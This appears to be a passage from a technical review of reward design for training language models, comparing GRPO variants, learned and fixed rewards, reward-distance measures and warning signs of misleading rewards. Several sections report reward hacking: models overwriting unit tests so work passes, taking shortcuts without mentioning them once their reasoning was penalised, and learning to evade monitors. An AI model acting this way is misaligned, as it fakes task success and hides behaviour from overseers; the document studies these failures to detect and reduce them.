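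Separate normalisation is most useful when the components have arbitrary scales. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that the components that vary most can dominate GRPO's advantages and encourage reward hacking. Reweighting components according to their variance avoided this in its tests on translation and instruction following. Whether this helps depends on why one component varies more. The developer should correct for it if noise runs from 0 to 100 only because of the units, but if the penalty for a collision is 100 because a collision is a hundred times worse than a delay, the correction removes a deliberate choice.

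In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO generally beat GRPO. Over five runs on a tool-use benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not solve the problem, because the model then never learned the format.

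GDPO's results in mathematics were less impressive than the comparison with GRPO suggests. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model did better when it received the length reward only for correct answers, and GDPO raised its AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 57.7%.

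*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's summed reward but changes the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and a component with a large scale can determine most of it. In one of the paper's examples, a single component accounts for 91.1% of the variance. *CorrGRPO* instead divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between components, including each component's correlation with itself, which is 1. Scale doesn't affect correlations, so it no longer affects the divisor.

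In the earlier example with format worth 0.1, only one component varies on each prompt, so the divisor is 1 for both prompts. The advantages are ±0.5 when correctness differs and ±0.05 when format differs, which preserves the ten-to-one ratio the developer chose.

On programming problems with seven reward components, the largest model trained with the formula, at 7 billion parameters, averaged 51.5% across four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. However, if two components with unequal weights are exactly opposed within a group, the correlations in the formula add up to zero. The divisor is then the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the advantages become enormous unless the software caps them.

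### Penalties that change only the visible sign

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a programming task succeed 30% of the time, but it can also take a shortcut that always passes the tests. Passing earns 1 point, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 on average, a shortcut that the model mentions earns 0.5, and a shortcut that it doesn't mention earns 1. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers the reward for a mentioned shortcut to -4, but the unmentioned shortcut still earns the most.

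In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Hacking-related language fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

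Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026) also reports that solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The rise in shortcuts, however, could have come from ordinary training on the task reward. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

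A penalty based on a monitor's judgement of the behaviour itself can work better, but models can learn to evade that too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and Engels (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming tasks where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. The model learned to exploit systematic flaws even in highly accurate monitors. Monitors that revealed more about what they were detecting suppressed cheating more, but the model also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems could reduce cheating, perhaps because honest attempts then succeeded more often. Wong and Engels used these findings to design monitors for medical conversations and biographies, and some of these monitors brought reward hacking back to its level before training.

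## What happened when learned and fixed rewards were tried on the same tasks?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, five groups trained language models on rewards learned from demonstrations and compared the results with those of other training methods on the same models. The fixed rewards in these comparisons ranged from an average of two scores to a program that checks the answer. Neither kind of reward did better in every comparison. The policies had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's leading models, which are much larger.

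### Learned weights against a fixed average

PARED is most like the three-route example, because both of its rewards use measured features. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer a set of prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child, producing 4,000 demonstrations. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other six features were the response's length and the shares of five topics.

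The discriminator has 44 weights, one for each feature, each feature's square and each product of two features. Each audience has its own set of weights. The policy's reward is log D, where D is the estimated probability that a response came from the expert.

The fixed reward is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each reward for the same number of steps with the same KL penalty. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the trained model's responses with the original model's, showing each pair in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie and excluded it from the win rate. They repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B.

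| Training | Qwen's win rate against the original model | Gemma's win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fixed reward, from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED, from the original model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed reward, after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED, after SFT | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, the two rewards tied when training began from the original model. After SFT, PARED raised the win rate by about 7 points, while the fixed reward lowered it by about 5. The fixed reward is highest when both scores are at their maximum, whatever the demonstrations look like, so training on it can undo some of what SFT taught. It also uses the same formula for both audiences, which may have suited them unequally, since the win rate fell more for children (85.8% to 79.0%) than for adults (71.9% to 68.6%). But PARED used six more features, so part of its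 lead may come from those rather than from learning the weights.

On Gemma, the fixed reward did better than the learned one from both starting points. SFT had left Gemma level with the original model, which suggests that writing more like GPT-5.1 would do little to improve Gemini's ratings. A reward that pulls the policy towards the demonstrations therefore can't help much, whereas the fixed reward can push the two scores past those of the demonstrations. When PARED started from the original Gemma, it also barely moved the policy. By the end of training, the discriminator could distinguish Gemma's responses from the demonstrations almost as well as at the start.

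PARED did better than SFT when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, SFT alone won 57.9% of decided comparisons on Qwen, while PARED won 64.6% when trained from the original model and 65.5% when trained after SFT. With 4,000 demonstrations, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method, came close to PARED. DPO trains the policy to prefer the expert's response to one of the model's own, without building a separate reward. It won 82.0% after SFT, and its margin of error overlaps PARED's.

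It isn't clear why PARED helped Qwen after SFT. A measure of the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled during training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, so closer imitation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Training on its own responses may have helped the model, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Gemini's judgments may also just reflect the style or length of the new responses, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge. They used one evaluating model and one random seed, and the demonstrations came from a language model rather than from people.

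A comparison from chip design also favours the learned reward. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the policy places a chip's large blocks one at a time. Chen and colleagues kept the policy network from MaskPlace, an earlier system that rewards short wiring, and replaced the reward with one learned from 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single chip. They tried learning it in two ways, with IQ-Learn and with a model trained to prefer the expert's position for a block to a random one.

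Both learned rewards gave better results than the wiring reward on the two chips where policies were compared with the expert's layouts. The preference-based reward almost always ranked the expert's position first on the chips it was trained on, but much less often on a very different chip. IQ-Learn fitted the training chips less closely but did better on the unfamiliar one.

### Frozen and refitted rewards

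PARED normally refits its discriminator throughout training, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's recent responses and the matching demonstrations. To test whether refitting matters, Wiliński and colleagues repeated the Qwen run after SFT with a frozen reward, fitting the discriminator only once.

The average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, nearly three times the demonstrations' average of 532. The discriminator's weights show why. It measures length in units of 2,048 tokens, so this growth is a change from 0.28 to 0.72. For adults, the weights were +2.57 on length and +2.75 on its square, which together add

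2.57 × (0.72 - 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.72² - 0.28²) ≈ 2.3

to the log-odds that a response came from the expert. That multiplies the odds by about ten. (The sum leaves out the products of length with other features, some of which have positive weights and some negative.) By the end, a randomly chosen response from the policy outscored a randomly chosen demonstration about 92% of the time. Yet the policy won only 58.1% of comparisons with the original model, far below the 79.0% of the SFT model it had started from.

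With refitting, responses grew only from 553 tokens to 648. As with the friendly sign-off in the earlier example, the refitted reward stopped favouring length once the policy overused it. Wiliński and colleagues also ran both versions without length in the feature map:

| Features | Starting model | Win rate, frozen reward | Win rate, refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
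| Eight, with length | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

When the length feature was removed, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one, so most of the benefit of refitting came from correcting that one bad feature. A developer who had left length out from the start would have had little need to refit, but would have had to suspect in advance that length was a problem.

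Leaving length out may even have been the better remedy when training began from the original model, where the refitted reward reached 84.6% without length and 72.1% with it. However, the researchers evaluated the two feature sets in separate batches, so comparisons within each set are more reliable than comparisons between them.

The frozen reward didn't cause runaway length when training started from the original model. It may have done so after SFT because SFT had already made the policy's responses hard to tell from the demonstrations. At the start of the refitted run after SFT, the discriminator ranked a demonstration above a policy response only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weights fitted to such small differences may mean little, and a frozen reward keeps training the policy on them for the whole run.

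A frozen reward can fail in this way without any explicit length feature. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research paper abstracts, using 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. They prompted it only to write a plausible abstract and didn't mention biomedicine. In one run, a fixed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, provided the reward. Haiku compared a real abstract with a generated one and picked the one it judged to be real. The researchers told Haiku in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical.

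With Haiku as a frozen judge, the reward rose steadily, but by the final checkpoint 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which is not a biomedical topic by the paper's definition. With RAL's judge, which kept training alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first and then returned to about its starting level. A judge that is still training can learn to detect an overused topic. However, freezing was not the only difference between the two runs. Haiku was a general-purpose model that compared pairs of abstracts and gave a reward of 0 or 1, while RAL's judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored one abstract at a time.

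Refitting doesn't always remove a length shortcut either. When Damani and colleagues gave VARL's discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length even though they kept updating it. The policy's stories swung between longer and shorter, much like the earlier alternation between Fast and Slow. The swings mostly stopped when they gave the discriminator the compressed descriptions instead. PARED's discriminator received length as one of eight named numbers, and its training data always included the original responses as well as recent ones. Either difference could explain why it settled.

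### A test that the model can edit

In Countdown-Code, a model must combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 4. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The model is told to leave the test unchanged, but the verifier runs whatever test it returns, so the model can earn full reward by swapping in a test that always passes.

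Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 15,000 demonstrations written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated by editing the test. They then continued training with either the verifier alone or VARL, which multiplies the verifier's verdict by the discriminator's score. They measured hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the returned test and the original test.

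With the verifier alone, the hacking rate ended above 96%, whether there was no KL penalty, a weak one or one ten times stronger. With VARL it was 1%. VARL also raised the share of problems the model really solved from 20% to 60%, close to the result with a verifier that always used the original test.

The KL penalty failed because it compares the policy with the fine-tuned model token by token. A response can rewrite a line or two of the test and keep nearly the same tokens everywhere else, so the penalty is small. The discriminator scores both files as a whole, which makes an edited test easy to recognise.

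VARL's success is still surprising, because a tenth of the demonstrations were hacks. The table shows how an ideal discriminator would score each kind of response if it looked only at whether the model edited the test. The scores depend on how common hacks are among the policy's passing responses.

| Share of hacks in the policy's passing responses | Score for a hack | Score for an honest solution |
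|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

This explains why hacking could not become dominant. During the VARL run, hacking rose around step 30 and then fell, as expected once hacks became more typical of the policy than of the demonstrations. But the table does not explain why the rate would fall below 10%. At 1%, hacks are rarer in the policy's output than in the demonstrations, so an ideal discriminator would favour them.

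The replay buffer is a likely explanation. Damani and colleagues drew half of the discriminator's examples of model output from a random sample of everything that had passed so far. The burst of hacks around step 30 would have stayed in that sample, so the discriminator would have kept classifying hacks as policy output long after they became rare. If so, the result depends partly on the timing of that burst, and VARL might not always remove a bad habit that also appears in the demonstrations.

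The same paper tested VARL on two tasks where the verifier was sound but incomplete. In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and training on unit tests alone raised it about as much. But the model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. The model trained with VARL made edits about as small as those of human programmers.

In story writing, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on a fixed reward, the language-model judge's verdict alone, did slightly better on this measure, which was the closest to what it had trained on. But its stories resembled human writing much less than VARL's did. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none under the other methods.

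### Why multiplying beat adding

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the verifier's verdict instead of multiplying the two. Adding made little difference in bug fixing but did much worse on Countdown-Code.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the discriminator gives them 0.5 whether or not they succeed. Hacks always pass, but the discriminator recognises them and gives them 0.05. The average rewards are then:

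| Strategy | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Hack | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

If the discriminator's score is added to the reward for passing, a hack still earns the full point for passing after the discriminator has caught it. Honest attempts would then have to succeed more than 55% of the time to compete, and a model that has switched to hacking gets no practice at making them. If the two rewards are multiplied instead, a 10% success rate is enough.

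Giving the discriminator more weight would also make honest attempts score higher than hacks when the scores are added. If its score counted three times, an honest attempt would earn 1.70 on average and a hack 1.15. But a wrong answer that looked right would then earn 1.50, so the reward would provide little incentive for correct answers. Multiplying the scores avoids this because a wrong answer always earns zero.

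Bug fixing has no such conflict, because a small edit raises the discriminator's score and can still pass the tests. The policy can therefore improve on both at once under either formula.

Multiplication protects against hacks only if the discriminator recognises them. If it scored hacks 0.5, like everything else, they would receive a reward of 0.50 and honest attempts would receive 0.10.

### Reference answers without a verifier

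Unlike VARL, RAL doesn't need a verifier. Bou and colleagues tested it on three tasks, using a verifier only to measure the results. The first task was multiplying two four-digit numbers, and the second was their own version of Countdown-Code. In the third, the model read a SMILES string, which describes a molecule's structure in a line of text, and worked out the chemical formula. For example, the string CCO represents ethanol, whose formula is C2H6O. The string leaves out the hydrogen atoms, so the model has to infer how many there are.

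They varied the judge's size while keeping the policy the same. For comparison, they also trained with the verifier alone, a VARL-style product of the judge and verifier, and SFT.

| Task and policy size | Verifier | Judge of the policy's size | Larger judge | Judge × verifier | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6 billion | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4 billion) | 92.5% | 0.5% |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32 billion) | 85.4% | 44.9% |
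| SMILES to formula, 8 billion | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32 billion) | 77.6% | 94.5% |

On the first two tasks, the larger judge's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, so it is best read as matching the verifier. It also had more training time, because Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines on the grounds that it has to learn its reward during training. The 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the verifier on Countdown-Code only after 4,000 steps. For every method, they reported the best accuracy it reached on the held-out problems, which slightly inflates all the figures.

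Larger judges also gave better partial credit, in that their scores more closely tracked how far a wrong answer was from the right one. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is why RAL beat the verifier on SMILES. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt. If each has a 10% chance of being right, all eight will be wrong 43% of the time, and a verifier that gives them all zero leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. A judge can still give a higher score to a formula that is off by one hydrogen atom than to one that is far off.

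Partial credit can't be the whole explanation, though. Multiplying the judge's score by the verifier's also gives every wrong answer zero, and this combined reward beat the verifier alone by almost 10 points, about the same margin as the judge of the same size achieved on its own.

SFT beat every reward by a wide margin on SMILES but was useless for multiplication. The reference answers contain no reasoning, so SFT teaches the model to write the answer immediately, and a small model can't multiply four-digit numbers that way. Bou and colleagues suggest that working out a formula depends less on explicit reasoning, and SFT's 94.5% on SMILES supports this. For a task like that, a developer with nearly 18,000 reference answers would do better to use SFT than a learned or fixed reward.

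They then used RAL on the National Institutes of Health grant abstracts, a task that has no verifier. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. People with or working towards a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to pick out the generated one. They picked the wrong one 55% of the time for RAL, 44% for the same model before training, and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models made fewer mistakes, picking the wrong abstract 35% of the time on average for RAL, compared with at most 4% for the model before training, SFT and the commercial models.

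These figures measure resemblance to funded abstracts, which is not enough for a grant writer. The model is given only the title, so it has to invent the preliminary findings that a convincing abstract cites, and the judge rewards an invented finding as long as it looks real.

### Can a discriminator teach correctness on its own?

Damani and colleagues also trained with VARL's discriminator but without the verifier. In bug fixing, this produced small, human-looking edits but no gain in accuracy. On Countdown-Code, there was little hacking, but accuracy hardly improved. They concluded that an edit's style is easier to learn from demonstrations than its correctness, which the demonstrations show only implicitly. RAL's judge, also used without a verifier, performed as well as a verifier on two tasks.

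The most visible difference between VARL and RAL is the size of the model that judges the policy. VARL's discriminator is a copy of the policy with a classifier on top, while RAL's best judge on Countdown-Code was about 19 times the size of the policy. In RAL's experiments, larger judges consistently did better, and small ones levelled off or got worse on Countdown-Code. But a judge no larger than the policy still reached 71.8% on Countdown-Code and 86.1% on multiplication, so size alone can't explain why the policy learned so little from VARL's discriminator.

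Training length may matter as much. Damani and colleagues made one pass through their data, which was about 117 steps and 120,000 responses on Countdown-Code. RAL's largest judge needed 4,000 steps and about two million responses to overtake the verifier, with the same policy learning rate. Bou and colleagues argue that a discriminator detects superficial differences first, then deeper ones after the policy has learned to match the superficial ones. If they are right, VARL's training may have ended while its discriminator was still rewarding style.

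RAL's judge also got help from its prompt, which the phrase "reference answers alone" leaves out. On Countdown-Code, the prompt included the rules for a valid solution and whether the model had edited the test. On multiplication, it described the reference answers as exact products. A capable language model can use instructions like these to check an answer before seeing any examples. A developer can easily write such a prompt for arithmetic, but writing one for a good bug fix would be much harder.

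The tasks differ too, even where they share a name. A bug fix can be written in many styles, but a product or a formula leaves almost no room for style, so correctness is nearly the only thing that separates a policy's answers from the references. On Countdown-Code, Bou and colleagues removed every reference solution that edited the test, and they saw little hacking. They attribute the difference from VARL's experiment to the cheating demonstrations that Damani and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. This means that the 96% hacking rate applies to a model that had already been trained on examples of cheating, not to verifiers with editable tests in general.

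RARO helps show whether a critic's size matters because it uses the same model as critic and policy. Cai and colleagues used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make 24 from four whole numbers. The model scored 54.4%, compared with 57.7% when trained with a verifier and 40.7% with SFT. A critic can therefore come close to a verifier without being larger than the policy. RARO's critic also had the advantages of reasoning in writing before deciding and seeing the expert's answer next to the policy's.

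The gap was wider where answers are harder to check. Checking whether four numbers make 24 takes a line of arithmetic, but checking the answer to a hard mathematics problem can mean solving it again. On a collection of general mathematics problems, RARO's 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for the one trained with a verifier. RARO still beat the next best method without a verifier by 8.2 points. On poetry, which has no correct answer to check, RARO's poems beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, compared with 5.9% for SFT.

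R-AIRL labels the model's attempts by their final answers, which gives it direct information about correctness. Fanconi and colleagues tested it with three models on three sets of questions in mathematics, science and medicine, and it beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations. That count uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, so R-AIRL had three chances to beat SFT in each. After training, using the learned reward to pick one of 16 answers written by the model gave higher accuracy than a random pick in 26 of 27 tests.

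These results suggest that reference answers contain enough information to teach correctness, at least where answers are short. But a discriminator needs help to extract it, such as greater size, much longer training, a statement of the rules, room to reason or labels based on the answers. VARL's discriminator had none of these when it worked alone. It needed them less in the full method, where the verifier checked correctness. Nobody has yet shown that a judge alone can teach correctness on tasks like bug fixing, and the obvious experiment would be a long training run with a large judge.

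### Training that doesn't settle

A refitted discriminator's score for the same answer changes during training, unlike a fixed verifier's, and most of these groups reported problems as a result.

Only Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability in their runs. PARED's discriminator is a simple statistical model with 44 weights for each audience, and the software can refit it almost from scratch each time. The other methods use a whole language model as the discriminator, which changes gradually and can lose what it learned earlier.

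Damani and colleagues say they reduced VARL's instability through engineering but didn't eliminate it. They trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, showed it old responses as well as new ones, left out responses that failed the verifier, and paused its updates whenever it was right more than 80% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tested such measures by removing them one at a time when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The full method scored 41.3% and SFT scored 35.7%. The score fell to 35.4% without the store of old answers and to 35.9% without the critic's written reasoning, so each change removed all or nearly all of the advantage over SFT. Showing the critic one answer at a time instead of a pair lowered the score to 36.9%, and removing the option of a tie lowered it to 38.6%.

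R-AIRL's accuracy depended on how often the discriminator gave a score. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% with one score at the end of each response, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token. SFT reached 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the drop to the discriminator's mistakes, which add more noise when every token has its own score. They also found that the learned reward could keep rising while accuracy didn't, and they list collapse onto a narrow range of responses and the extra computation among the method's limitations.

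RAL was least stable on its hardest task, writing grant abstracts. During training, Bou and colleagues saw the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly drop when the policy produced abstracts that the judge misclassified, then recover as the judge learned to detect them. Although they had added a store of old abstracts and a slowly changing copy of the judge to smooth the rewards, the share of abstracts that fooled outside evaluators still rose and fell between checkpoints. The quality of the final model therefore depended partly on when they stopped training.

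## How can one tell that a reward has misled the policy?

The training reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting a fault in the reward. To tell which is happening, a developer needs to check it against something else, such as a second reward, a second policy or an independent score.

### Comparing two rewards directly

A developer who knows the true reward can subtract it from the learned one at every step, but the differences can be badly misleading. Doubling a reward produces a difference as large as the reward itself, but the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping can also change the reward at every step without changing the best policy. Conversely, rewards of 0.001 and -0.001 hardly differ, yet a policy that maximises one minimises the other.

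Suppose a robot is either at its depot or at a charger, and at each step it can stay or switch. The first reward below gives 1 for every step that ends at the charger. The second looks like its opposite, because it gives −7 for going to the charger and 10 for leaving it.

| Move | First reward | Second reward | First, canonicalised | Second, canonicalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | -1 |
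| Depot to charger | 1 | -7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Charger to depot | 0 | 10 | -0.5 | -1 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second reward is twice the first plus a potential-based term, with gamma at 0.9 and a potential of -10 at the charger. The best policy under both rewards is to go to the charger and stay there.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that recognises such pairs. Its first step, canonicalisation, removes any shaping. For a reward that ignores the action, the formula is

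C(s, s') = R(s, s') + gamma × M(s') - M(s) - gamma × M

where M(s) is the average reward for moves out of s, and M is the average over all moves. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 3, M(s) also falls by 3, and the two changes cancel. For the move from depot to charger, the second reward gives -7 + 0.9 × 6.5 + 3.5 - 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.

The second step removes differences of scale by using a correlation:

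distance = √((1 - correlation) / 2)

The two raw rewards have a correlation of -0.57, but after canonicalisation their correlation is 1, so the distance between them is 0. Exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return the developer loses by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit can be very loose. If every reward is +1 or -1 and gamma is 0.9, a distance of 0.1 guarantees at best that the loss is no more than 16, when the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 20.

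The distance also depends on which moves the developer includes in the correlation. For a maze, the researchers built a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's moves and 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random moves.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, designed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version replaces each reward by

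average over s' of [R(s, a, s') + gamma × V(s') - V(s)]

where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The average covers only next states that can really follow, weighted by their probability. It therefore treats the earlier turn that paid +5 for a clear road and -5 for a jam like one that always pays 0. The method then rescales both rewards to the same length and measures how far apart they are.

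Suppose a developer switches to a policy because the learned reward rates it at least as highly as the old one. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards. Some switch of this kind also loses at least another constant times that distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC provides neither bound. Its own limit on the loss grows with the magnitude of the reward, which shaping can increase without changing the gap between the best and worst returns.

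Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated arm-reaching task, sampling noise produced a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, when it should be zero. The distance for an opposite reward was 1.7, so the estimates still ranked the equivalent reward as closer.

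A STARC distance holds only for the environment in which the developer computes it. The reward in the junction example penalized the robot 0.02 for turning left and 0.19 for turning right. On the original map, it ranks policies as the true reward does, so the distance is 0. After the city swaps the two turns, it ranks them in the opposite order, and the distance is 2, the maximum. EPIC doesn't depend on the map, because it also averages over moves that the training environment doesn't allow. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward can be inaccurate on those moves because they are so unlike its training data.

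Both distances need a reference reward, which is the larger obstacle for IRL because a developer who had one would seldom need IRL. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group of similar rewards. This can catch a fault in one method, but methods that all assume an optimal expert may make the same mistake.

In reward shaping, the developer can compare the shaped reward with the original task reward. Adding a potential-based term should leave the EPIC distance between them at 0, so a clearly positive distance suggests a coding mistake. A distance of 0 is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because EPIC also ignores added constants, which can change the best policy in tasks that end. With reweighting, the distance between the starting reward and the current one measures how far the objective has moved, but not whether the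 change was right.

### Training a new policy on the reward

A developer without a reference reward can freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and compare the result with the demonstrator. This is a harder test than checking the policy that IRL produced, because that policy trained alongside a changing reward.

Gleave and colleagues ran this test on AIRL in the maze task from its original paper, where higher (less negative) returns are better:

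| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | -5.2 | -6.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | -5.4 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | -5.1 | -30.7 | -29.0 |

Both original policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, so checking them alone would not have revealed a problem with the rewards. The state-only result conflicts with Fu and colleagues' finding that a state-only reward transferred to a changed maze, which suggests that transfer is sensitive to training details.

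McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures in rewards learned from comparisons between attempts. On the running task Half-Cheetah, training the original policy more between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made new policies worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons then covered mostly good running, which left the reward unreliable for the clumsy movements of an untrained policy. In a small grid environment, averaging five learned rewards prevented the failures.

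*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that corrected rewards generally worked for new policies, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance worsened when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

A good reward can fail the retraining test because the training algorithm failed. The developer can check for this by running the algorithm on a similar task with a known reward. GAIL can also fail the test even when its original policy is good, because a perfectly matched discriminator can't train a new policy.

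Passing the test in one environment isn't conclusive either. A reward that correctly ranks the Middle route first but swaps Fast and Slow will pass until Middle closes. Closing Middle in a simulator would expose the error only if the developer knew which route the driver would take instead.

With reweighting, the equivalent test is to train a new policy with the final weights fixed from the start. If it behaves differently from the original policy, the order in which the weights changed affected the result. A fault in the reward's components could still mislead both policies, so the developer also needs a measure that wasn't part of the reward.

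### Warning signs during training

Some problems show up before training ends, and a developer can watch for them at little cost.

| What to watch | Applies to | Warning sign | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's ranking | IRL | The policy's output scores above the experts' | The policy makes the experts' usual choice more consistently than they do |
| Training score and held-out score | Both | One rises while the other falls | A steady gap, because one judge is stricter |
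| A single feature | Both | It drifts away from the demonstrations or the starting model | The task calls for the change, such as longer answers to harder questions |
| Log of the weights | Reweighting, and IRL with named features | An important component's weight falls towards zero | Weights cycle around a target, or all grow together |

The usual measure of a discriminator's ranking is AUC, the probability that a random demonstration scores above a random output from the policy. An AUC of 0.5 means the discriminator can't tell the two apart. Wiliński and colleagues' frozen reward, which favoured length, ended with an AUC of 0.076, while the refitted one stayed near 0.54.

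An AUC slightly below 0.5 is less worrying. Suppose the driver takes Middle on 80% of trips, the robot always takes it, and the reward ranks Middle first. The driver's trip ties with the robot's 80% of the time and scores lower 20% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUC of 0.4, although the robot has done nothing wrong.

The best evidence on held-out scores comes from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model marks as met or not met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72%.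 On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 21.5 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues treat the divergence between the curves as the warning sign, not the size of the gap. A judge that is always 30 points too generous would produce a large gap, but it couldn't make one curve rise while the other falls. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's own errors could change as the policy changes. Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline in most of their runs. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses led to lower scores than using the unmodified reward.

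In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at individual criteria. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, which looks more like ordinary marking error than growing exploitation.

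They also found a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software measures how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. Across four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

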